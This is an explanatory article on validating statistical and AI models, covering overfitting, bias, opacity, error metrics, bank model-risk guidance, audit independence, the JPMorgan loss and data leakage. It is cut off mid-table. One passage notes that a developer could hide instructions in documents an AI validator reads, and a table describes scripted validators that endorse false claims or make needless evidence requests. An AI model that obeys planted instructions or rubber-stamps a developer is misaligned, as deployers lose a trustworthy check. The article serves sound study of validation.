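# Validating AI models independently: overfitting, bias, opacity and the limits of testing

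## What model risk is and how overfitting, bias and opacity cause it

A model is a system that uses statistical or learned rules to turn input data into estimates, decisions or text. Models calculate credit scores, estimate which hospital patients will deteriorate, filter spam and generate chatbots' answers. People act on these outputs, often with no way to check them at the time. The usual safeguard is independent validation, in which people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval assess how reliable it is and what its limits are. Those who build a model are called developers, those who use it are deployers, and those who test it are validators.

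Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described both causes in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A model may contain errors, which can enter anywhere from the choice of sample to the computer code. A sound model can also do harm if a bank applies it to a product or market it was not designed for. The regulators added that a bank can misuse a model unintentionally, by continuing to use it unchanged after its customers have changed.

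A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how a model can be sound for one use and dangerous for another. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of their models learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced the pattern. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana pointed out that a pneumonia model with this pattern is a good one for a health insurer but needs repair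 before a doctor relies on it. The insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, whereas the doctor is deciding what that care should be.

### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers build a learned model by giving a learning procedure a batch of past cases with known outcomes, called the training set, rather than by writing the rules by hand. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. Developers usually train several versions, with different inputs or degrees of complexity, and compare them on a second batch, the tuning set. They hold back a third batch, the test set, until the end and use it only to measure the version they chose. A lender with records of 10,000 old loans might use 7,000 for training, 1,500 for tuning and 1,500 for testing. The test set is necessary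 because the version that does best on the tuning set does so partly by luck.

Many machine-learning researchers call the tuning set a "validation set". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids that usage in its glossary of AI terms because "validation" in medical device regulations already means objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A developer who reports that a model "did well in validation" may mean only that it scored better than the other candidate models on the tuning set.

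### Overfitting, bias and opacity

Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the data used to build or select a model, which makes the model do worse on new cases. A commuter whose bus was late on three rainy Tuesdays, for unrelated reasons, overfits if he then leaves home early every rainy Tuesday. A model with many parameters can learn many such rules, and each one improves its performance on the data used to build it.

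Bias, in this field, means systematic differences between groups of people in a model's errors or outcomes. Dictation software that transcribes most speakers accurately but garbles every other sentence from people with a strong regional accent is biased in this sense, even if its average error rate looks acceptable. Statisticians also use the word for an error that pushes all estimates the same way, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everybody. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices covers both senses. It describes AI bias as a systematic tendency to produce incorrect results, which can affect all of the intended patients or only some.

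A model is opaque when people can't tell from its design or parameters why it produced a particular output. A driver faces a small version of this problem when her satnav suddenly routes her off the motorway and she can't tell whether there is a crash ahead or the map is out of date. The developer of a large neural network can print out every parameter and still not know why the network turned down a particular applicant.

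Opacity does harm by hiding a model's other faults, though an opaque model can still be perfectly accurate. The pneumonia researchers had trained neural networks that scored 0.86 at ranking patients in one dataset, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77. The researchers still rejected the networks. They had spotted the asthma rule only because another of their models consisted of rules in plain words, and they assumed that the networks had learned it too. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers knew several ways to repair that fault but had no way to find the others. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern but let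 them correct it by changing a single weight.

Their worry seems to have been justified. Two decades later, a readable model also associated chest pain and heart disease with a lower risk of death. Caruana wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), that the old network had probably learned the same patterns without anyone noticing.

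An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem with the asthma rule, because the test patients had gone through the same hospitals and received the same intensive care. The rule would have held for them too and, if anything, raised the model's score, so this was not overfitting.

### Measuring errors: an invented lender

Suppose a lender uses a model to score 1,000 loan applicants, but lends to all of them and ignores the scores until it knows who repaid. If it had refused the applicants with bad scores, it would never have found out whether they would have defaulted. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 100 default, including 60 of the 150 the model flagged as likely defaulters.

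| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Repaid | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of defaulters that the model flags, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of good borrowers that it does not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers that it flags, which is 90 of 900, or 10%, and it always equals 100% minus the specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged borrowers who default, which is 60 of 150, or 40%.

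People often confuse specificity with positive predictive value. The model wrongly flags only 10% of good borrowers, yet 60% of its flags are wrong, because good borrowers outnumber bad ones nine to one. Positive predictive value therefore depends on the share of borrowers who default, even if the model stays the same. If only 50 of the 1,000 borrowers were going to default, and sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, the model would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 95 others, so its positive predictive value would fall to 24%.

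Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is misleading here. The lender's model classifies 870 of 1,000 people correctly (87%), but a rule that flags nobody would classify 900 correctly. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) class accuracy as an "improper" measure, meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the right ones.

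A model usually flags a case when the probability it estimates is above a cut-off. If the lender lowers the cut-off, it catches more defaulters but also turns away more good borrowers. The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which can't be decided by statistics. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour.

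The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks people, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Pairing each of the lender's 100 defaulters with each of its 900 good borrowers gives 90,000 pairs. If the defaulter has the higher risk score in 72,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.8.

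AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women whose data were not used to build it. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the cut-off for advanced surgery.

This trick destroys calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. In the FDA glossary's example, of 100 patients with a predicted 20% chance of breast cancer, about 20 should turn out to have it. A rough check is to compare the sum of the predicted probabilities with the number of actual events. For the lender, the sum should be about 100, but dividing each probability by 100 would reduce it to about 1. Calibration is not enough either. A model that gave every applicant a 10% risk would pass the rough check but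 have an AUROC of 0.5, because it would rank all borrowers equally.

All of these figures describe the 1,000 borrowers as one mass, and that is how overfitting can turn into bias. The lender's model makes 130 mistakes, the 90 false alarms and the 40 missed defaulters. Say that 950 of the borrowers are salaried and 50 are self-employed, and that the model has learned to treat an uneven monthly income as a danger sign. For a salaried worker it often is one, since it may mean lost hours or a lost job. For a plumber with her own business it is just how income arrives. Now compare two versions of the model:

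| | Errors, salaried (950) | Errors, self-employed (50) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the uneven-income rule | 115 (12%) | 15 (30%) | 130 |
| Without it | 127 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 133 |

A developer who picks the version with the fewest errors keeps the rule. The model has then fitted a peculiarity of a sample that is 95% salaried, and its error rate for the self-employed is two and a half times as high. If the model is also opaque, nobody will find the rule by inspecting the model. The numbers are made up, but the same thing can happen whenever a group is small and the developer looks only at a single overall score.

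### From banking to medicine and general-purpose AI

Formal model validation came early in banking. US guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models dates from 1997, although the OCC (2026) has now withdrawn it. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) called for validators to be as independent as possible from the people who build the models. The regulator had by then seen several banks rely on wrong prices or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their profits and reputations. The 2011 guidance widened the subject from validation to the whole life of a model, and it stood until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026. In medicine, the FDA draft of 2025 raises similar concerns. It recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices evaluate performance across subgroups of patients, and it warns about opacity and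 about input data that change after a device goes on sale. Guidance on general-purpose AI came last. The April 2026 banking guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but in November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who look at how banks use such systems. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the framework supplements existing model risk practice instead of setting up a separate regime.

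### The three parts of a validation

Bank regulators divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and the division works well outside banking too.

To judge conceptual soundness, the validator examines how the developer built the model and whether the design suits the job. Much of this work involves checking data. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) lists checks for missing incomes, impossible credit scores, and irrelevant inputs that only add noise. The validator also checks for data leakage here, because leakage is a fault in how the developer assembled the data. Comparison with other models is also part of this assessment; the regulators counted it as monitoring in 2011 but moved it to conceptual soundness in 2026. They now also accept interpretability measures as evidence where a model's theory gives a validator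 little to examine, so the assessment can include attempts to explain individual predictions or to look inside a language model.

Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. The lender's table is a small piece of this analysis, which also includes measuring overfitting on new cases, testing the model where people will use it and comparing its errors between groups. In back-testing, the validator checks forecasts against outcomes from a period not used in development. The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that a good score on data the developer had set aside is no substitute for this check.

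Ongoing monitoring repeats many of the same tests after approval, because customers, patients and markets change. Two steps fall outside the three parts. Somebody has to decide beforehand which models deserve this effort and who will do it, and somebody has to decide after testing whether the deployer may use the model and within what limits.

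## Deciding what to validate, who does it and what they may see

A validator tests a claim about a model, because nobody can test whether a model is good in general. The claim should be in writing before anyone runs a test, and it should name the use, the people whose cases the model will decide, and how much error the deployer will tolerate.

For the invented lender, it might read: "The model will decide which online applicants for small personal loans to refuse, and it will get no more than 15% of cases wrong, counting salaried and self-employed applicants separately." The separate count matters because both versions of the lender's model get about 13% of all cases wrong, so both would pass if the limit applied only to the overall error rate. With separate counts, the version with the uneven-income rule fails because it gets 30% of self-employed borrowers wrong, while the version without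 the rule passes in both groups.

The tolerance also determines how many cases the validator needs. If a model handles n independent cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) uses this bound to show how little a small test proves. If the lender's model had got all 50 self-employed borrowers right, its true error rate for that group could still be nearly 6%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 cases without a mistake, so a lender that wants to promise 1% has to find about 250 more self-employed borrowers.

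The claim being validated needs to cover more when a system acts on its own. According to Morrison Foerster, before a bank deploys such a system under the OCC's November 2026 framework, it may document what the system is and isn't for, who may start it, which data and systems it may access, what it may do there, and when a person may need to review or suspend it. For any model, the claim no longer applies once the use changes. The Federal Reserve advises banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider further analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls.

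### How much work a model deserves

No deployer has the resources to examine every model thoroughly. The April 2026 banking guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2, gives banks a way to decide how much scrutiny each model needs. A bank begins with the model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity, the assumptions it needs and the weaknesses of its data. The bank then considers exposure, meaning how much its business decisions depend on the model's output. It can often measure this by the size of the portfolio. The bank also considers purpose, and a model it uses to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than other models.

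Suppose the lender builds two models with the same technique and data. One decides who gets a loan, and the other which customers get a letter about savings accounts. Their inherent risk is about the same, but a mistake by the second model wastes only the postage on a letter. The regulators call exposure and purpose together "materiality", and for an immaterial model they accept that a bank may do little more than keep it on a list, watch its performance and notice if it becomes important. They also want banks to look at models in combination, since several may share data or use one another's outputs.

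SR 26-2 is much looser than SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance it replaced. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the 2011 guidance was aimed at banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the new guidance is aimed mainly at those with over $30 billion. The definition of a model is also narrower, covering only complex methods and excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Examiners cannot enforce the guidance and will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsound practices.

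The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they considered such models "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use them. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argued that the regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that it was dangerous to put nothing in its place. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems. By the middle of the year, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, though without prescribing any particular practice, according to a Reuters report that Tolomia (2026) summarised for Quartz.

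The OCC's "super intelligence" framework followed on 4 November. It has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. When those consequences are serious, a system may warrant less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

The OCC bases the risk rating on the consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than on technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This differs from SR 26-2, under which complexity raises a model's risk and a simple rule-based program may not count as a model at all. The OCC's approach seems better for deciding how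 deeply to test something, because the payments agent can lose money overnight.

The framework is no more binding on banks than SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster explains that it creates no new requirements and only tells banks what examiners may look at. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

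### Who should validate

To validate a model, a deployer can use its own staff, hire a firm, rely on a public body or, more recently, try AI agents. The law sometimes narrows the choice. The UK's bank regulator made independent validation one of five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, but a bank's own employees can do the work if they did not build the model. Canada's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, also calls for review by people independent of the developers and explicitly covers AI models. The EU's AI Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but it lets the developer of such a system carry out the required conformity assessment itself. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

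These rules differ so much partly because regulators disagree about what independence achieves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge, meaning criticism that can get a model changed, depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". According to Orrick, the old guidance gave details on separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their authority to challenge developers. Under the 2026 version, effective challenge requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The regulators dropped incentives from the definition, although they still mention conflicts of interest elsewhere. They now say that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure".

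Critics of that position think that whoever appoints and pays the validator largely decides the result. The best test of this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has made heavily polluting plants submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant picks and pays its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

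*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees an audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

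Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where the regulator was unlikely to question them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading below the limit. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions most.

The trial also shows that the terms of the job mattered more than the auditors' competence. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, the gap in honesty between the systems remained. The same firm was honest about one plant and much less honest about another, depending on the terms it worked under. Here the structure produced the rigour, so it is hard to argue that only rigour matters.

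The researchers changed four things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They doubt that any one change would have done much alone. A plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose, and an auditor whose work is checked still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring. The checks are easier to arrange for pollution than for models. A college could take another sample from the same drain, usually within about ten days. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a second validator who repeats a random share of the first one's tests, and the deployer has to plan and pay for that at the start.

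Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often had not taken all the readings. Before signing a contract, a deployer can likewise check whether the validator's fee would cover the planned tests.

### What went wrong at JPMorgan

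JPMorgan Chase had the structure regulators wanted, an internal Model Review Group that approved or rejected risk models. In early 2012 the group approved a model that helped traders incur one of the largest trading losses in history. *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs to bank regulators, describes what a Senate investigation found.

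The model calculated value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose in one ordinary day, usually with 95% or 99% confidence. In January 2012, a portfolio of credit derivatives run by the bank's Chief Investment Office pushed this figure above the bank-wide limit four days in a row. Instead of selling, the office hurried through approval of a new model, which one of its own analysts had built after a manager asked for lower results. The reviewers approved it despite unanswered questions about how it worked and how the office would run it. The new model halved the portfolio's value at risk on its first day.

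The traders had room under the limit again and kept buying, and the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value in three months. In May the bank concluded that the new model was badly understating the risk and brought back the old one. Staff had been entering trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and some of the formulas were wrong. The losses passed $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

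When the OCC later examined JPMorgan, it found that the reviewers had little power. The bank was still using 40 value-at-risk models that they had rejected. It had used another for several years without the required approval because the developers had never given the reviewers the documents they needed, and the reviewers had not told senior management. The OCC also found that the reviewers did not fully know how the bank was running its models, which would include the use of spreadsheets filled in by hand.

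A tougher review might not have prevented the loss, because people who ignore a correct model may well ignore a validator too. At the end of February, another of the bank's models showed that the Chief Investment Office could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The figure was almost exactly right, but one of the office's senior risk managers dismissed it as "garbage".

SR 26-2 is right that having a validation unit on the organisation chart does not guarantee rigorous review. JPMorgan had such a unit, but its reviewers were not rigorous, partly because they could not make anyone answer their questions. Banks therefore still need to get the structure right as well as ask for rigour. A deployer could check whether its validators are effective by counting how many models they have rejected and how many of those are still in use.

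Public bodies don't solve this problem either. No trader pays them, so they may be hard to corrupt, but they can still act too late. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to spot the trades and investigate them properly. The bank's published risk figures halved, doubled and then fell by a fifth within a year as it switched models, and the Senate letter records no objection from regulators at the time.

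### AI agents as validators

An AI agent has no fee to protect, but it may not solve the Gujarat problem, because somebody still writes its instructions and decides which findings to pass on. It also reads documents that the developer supplies, and a developer could hide instructions in them. Banks have to set their own rules for such agents.

Whether AI agents make good validators is still an open question, and the November 2026 paper by Ahmadi Achachlouei is about how to answer it. The paper tests a scoring method on five simple scripts, each imitating one way a validator might behave, but does not evaluate any AI agents. The concern behind the paper is that banks usually digitise their records and automate their routine tests when they bring in an agent, and then credit the agent with all the improvements.

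The proposed remedy is to first run automatic tests that don't use AI, then credit an AI agent only for faults those tests miss. Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit model with five faults in total, and the automatic tests caught three. One fault they missed was a note in which a developer called the model's calibration acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected.

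| Scripted behaviour | Faults found, of 5 | Faults the automatic tests missed, of 2 | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal validator | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the automatic tests | 3 | 0 | Adds nothing |
| Asks for more evidence everywhere | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms in 14 chances |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Endorses 3 false statements out of 3 |

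On the usual measure, in the second column, the four bad validators look identical and somewhat useful. The third column shows that none of them contributed anything. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a calibration check to the automatic tests, the count for the script that merely repeats those tests rose from three faults to four, though the script hadn't changed. A bank using the simple count would have thought its agent was improving.

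Since the author wrote both the faults and the scripts, the results show only that the scoring method can tell these behaviours apart. Three earlier versions of the test had serious flaws even though they passed all their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case.

The paper also gives a formula for whether an agent pays for itself. If setting one up costs $100,000, each validation adds $100 in running costs and staff time costs $150 an hour, an agent used on ten validations has to save more than 67 hours on each, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. With fifty validations, the figure falls to 14. In any case, Ahmadi Achachlouei would not let an agent waive a test or approve a model. That seems sensible for now, because an agent that can only propose findings can waste a validator's time but can't put a bad model into use.

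### What the validator may see

The last thing to settle before testing is how much the validator may see, because even a competent, independent validator can miss a fault if she sees too little.

If she can see only the model's outputs, she can submit cases from new borrowers, build an error table like the lender's and compare groups. She can also invent pairs of applicants who are identical except that one has a steady monthly income and the other an uneven one. If their scores differ, she has found the uneven-income rule without being shown it. But she can't discover a rule she never thought to look for, or tell whether her test cases were in the training data.

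Other kinds of access fill different gaps:

| Access | What it adds | What it still leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Unlimited tests on a fixed copy, and study of the model's internal activity | Why the developer built it this way, and often why it gives a particular answer |
| Training data | Checks for data leakage, missing groups and wrong records | How the model uses the data |
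| Documentation | The developer's choices, assumptions and discarded versions | Anything the developer left out or got wrong |

For many faults, the model's weights are not what the validator needs most, although for language models they allow methods that researchers have tried in audit experiments. The lender's training records would show at once that only 5% of borrowers were self-employed. In the pneumonia project, a one-line note in the documentation that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care would have explained more than all the neural network's parameters. JPMorgan's reviewers needed to see how staff actually ran the model, because a value-at-risk model's design documents would not necessarily mention that somebody was typing in the numbers.

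Access is hardest to get when the deployer has bought the model. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but it expects banks to apply the same principles to bought models as to their own. The bank or an outside party should validate the product, which includes understanding its design, data and performance. The bank should also keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the vendor refuses to explain the design, the bank has to rely mostly on that comparison, which can be slow because a lender may wait a year or more to find out who defaults.

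Vendors may also update a model after the validator has tested it. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC framework banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation for models that a third party supplies or continuously updates. A simpler approach is a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the tested version available.

Some vendors will show an outside firm what they won't show a customer, as long as the firm keeps it confidential. This can work, but if the vendor picks and pays the firm, it is the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The customer should choose the firm, or at least have somebody repeat a sample of its tests. The customer has the most power to insist on this, and on receiving documents, before it buys. The plan should say when the documents are due and which senior manager is told if they don't arrive, so that nobody uses the model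 for years while the validator waits.

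## Checking for overfitting and data leakage

Overfitting widens a model's generalisation gap, which is its error on new data minus its error on the training data. If the lender's model misclassifies 4% of its 7,000 training loans and 13% of new loans, the gap is 9 percentage points.

The gap alone is a poor measure of a model's quality. A model that flags borrowers at random has no gap and is useless. Some mistakes on new loans are also unavoidable, because people fall ill or lose their jobs after the lender has paid out. If even the best possible model would get 8% of new loans wrong, a model that makes no mistakes on the training loans must have a gap of at least 8 points, however many loans the developer used. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use this argument to show why classical learning theory, which sets limits on the gap, has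 little to offer once a model fits noisy data perfectly. The validator mainly wants to know the 13%, and the gap is a clue to why that figure is so high.

### Why a perfect fit doesn't prove overfitting

Textbooks used to say that as a model becomes more flexible, its error on new data first falls, because it learns real patterns, and then rises, because it learns chance patterns in the training data. On this view, a model with no training errors has overfitted, so a validator could diagnose overfitting from the training score alone.

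Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that how much a large neural network has overfitted cannot be judged from its training score. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It got every training image right and 86% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again got every training image right, but only 10% of the test images, no better than guessing.

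The textbook curve, in which error on new data falls and then rises as a model grows, turned out to be the left half of a longer one. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak when the model was just big enough to fit every training image. At that size it could not classify new digits at all. When the researchers made the model bigger still, the error fell again and ended up lower than before, a pattern they called double descent. Their explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters can fit every training case only with a very irregular curve, whereas a much larger one can fit the same cases in many ways, and the training procedure tends to find a smooth one.

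Many researchers call a perfect fit to the training data "benign overfitting" when it does no harm. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because overfitting is harmful by definition.

Researchers disagree about how well this is understood. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces both effects with simple linear models and says that decades-old theory covers them. On this account, a large model is safe if it tends towards simple solutions, and simplicity can be measured by how far the finished model compresses. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to accounts of this general type, saying that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to good performance on new data, and that these accounts appeal to simplicity where they should give a proof.

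For a validator the disagreement matters less than the numbers. One of the guarantees Wilson describes says that, with 95% confidence, the true error is at most the training error plus

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 20) / 2n],

where n is the number of training cases and C is the size of the compressed model in bits. For the lender's 7,000 loans and a tiny model of one kilobyte, the second term is 63 points, so the guarantee is worthless. To get it down to 5 points, the model would have to fit into about 36 bits, less than five characters of text. Wilson reports that such bounds do say something useful about language models with billions of parameters, but these have vastly more training data. The lender's 1,500 test loans pin down the error rate to within about 1.7 points and need no theory of simplicity.

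A model that fits its training data perfectly can also perform as badly on new data as textbooks predict. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines generative models that, as they grow, increasingly reproduce their training data instead of producing anything new. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls intermediate cases "tempered": the model is roughly right everywhere, but fitting the noise has made it clearly worse. Developers also often stop training as soon as the error on held-back data stops improving, which hides the double-descent peak in error. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent. A validator therefore can't tell from a model's size or training score whether it has overfitted, and needs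 to test it on cases the developer has never used.

### Choosing the best model also overfits

"Never used" has to rule out more than training, because a developer can also overfit a test set by using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 500 cases, and each model is right 80% of the time in general. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the truth, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high. The developer can therefore expect the model with the best score to get about 83.3%, but that model will still be right only 80% of the time on new cases.

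In practice, all 20 models are tested on the same 500 cases and tend to get the same hard ones wrong, so their scores are correlated. This reduces how much choosing the highest score inflates the result. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the expected excess halves, and the best model scores about 81.7%. But if the 500 cases happen to be easy, all 20 scores are too high, and comparing the models with one another won't reveal it. Testing once on a fresh set of cases addresses both problems.

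Trading strategies are the classic example, because they are easy to invent. Say a firm tests 1,000 strategies on ten years of past prices, and none of them is any good, so each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that a given strategy beats the market in all ten years is 1 in 1,024, so the firm can expect to find about one with a perfect record. That strategy's chance of beating the market next year is still one half. A validator who sees only that strategy cannot tell it from a good one, so she needs to know about the other 999.

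The lender can wait for new loans to test its model on, but the firm has only one history of past prices. Holding back the last few years helps a little, but anyone who remembers the crash of 2008 has already seen that part of the test set and will be drawn to strategies that would have survived it. The firm can only write the strategy down, leave it unchanged and see how it performs on new prices.

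Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured selection effects on 2,047 public datasets with two possible outcomes. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score, rather than one at random, raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average and raised it in 92% of datasets. Some of the gain was real, since some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that luck accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain in datasets of 2,000 rows but only a tenth at 10,000 rows. This estimate assumes that rerunning a model with different random numbers never makes it truly better, but the trend matches the theoretical prediction that luck should account for less of the gain as the test set grows.

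### How leakage gets into published results

Data leakage inflates scores more directly, by giving the model information in training or testing that it won't have in use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews in which researchers had found such errors in their own fields, affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

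Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found problems, so these counts are not an error rate. The share of affected papers ranges from 3 of 15 in one medical review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a minimum, since most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. They also use "leakage" broadly, to include test sets that don't represent the cases the claim is about, a problem others would call sampling bias.

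Kapoor and Narayanan then rechecked the research on predicting civil wars themselves. Political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), predicted these wars far better than logistic regression did. Of the twelve papers that had shared all their code and data, four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

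In one of the four, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.94. More than 95% of the values in its test data were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 inputs. The researchers had filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the other columns, including the outcome, war or peace. An estimated figure for a country's agricultural exports therefore contained information about whether a war had broken out. In the training data, the filled-in export figures for war and peace did not overlap at all, although the real figures overlapped a good deal. An appendix to the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gives the corrected AUROC as 0.64, below the 0.68 of one of the old logistic regressions. Two published critiques of the original paper had missed the error. Readers had little chance of spotting it because the paper did not report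 how much data was missing.

Another of the four papers used inputs that recorded the start of a civil war under another name. Without them, the best model was right 97.5% of the time, as often as a rule that predicts the same outcome as last year.

The errors probably sat under the most impressive claims because leakage produces impressive results, which then get published. A validator with little time should start with whatever score looks too good. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists other symptoms of leakage, such as suspiciously smooth progress during training and hardly any confusion between similar classes.

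### Which leaks matter most

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, trained models with and without one deliberate leak at a time, making 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Roth did much the same on a larger scale. The table gives the average rise in AUROC in hundredths:

| Leak | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
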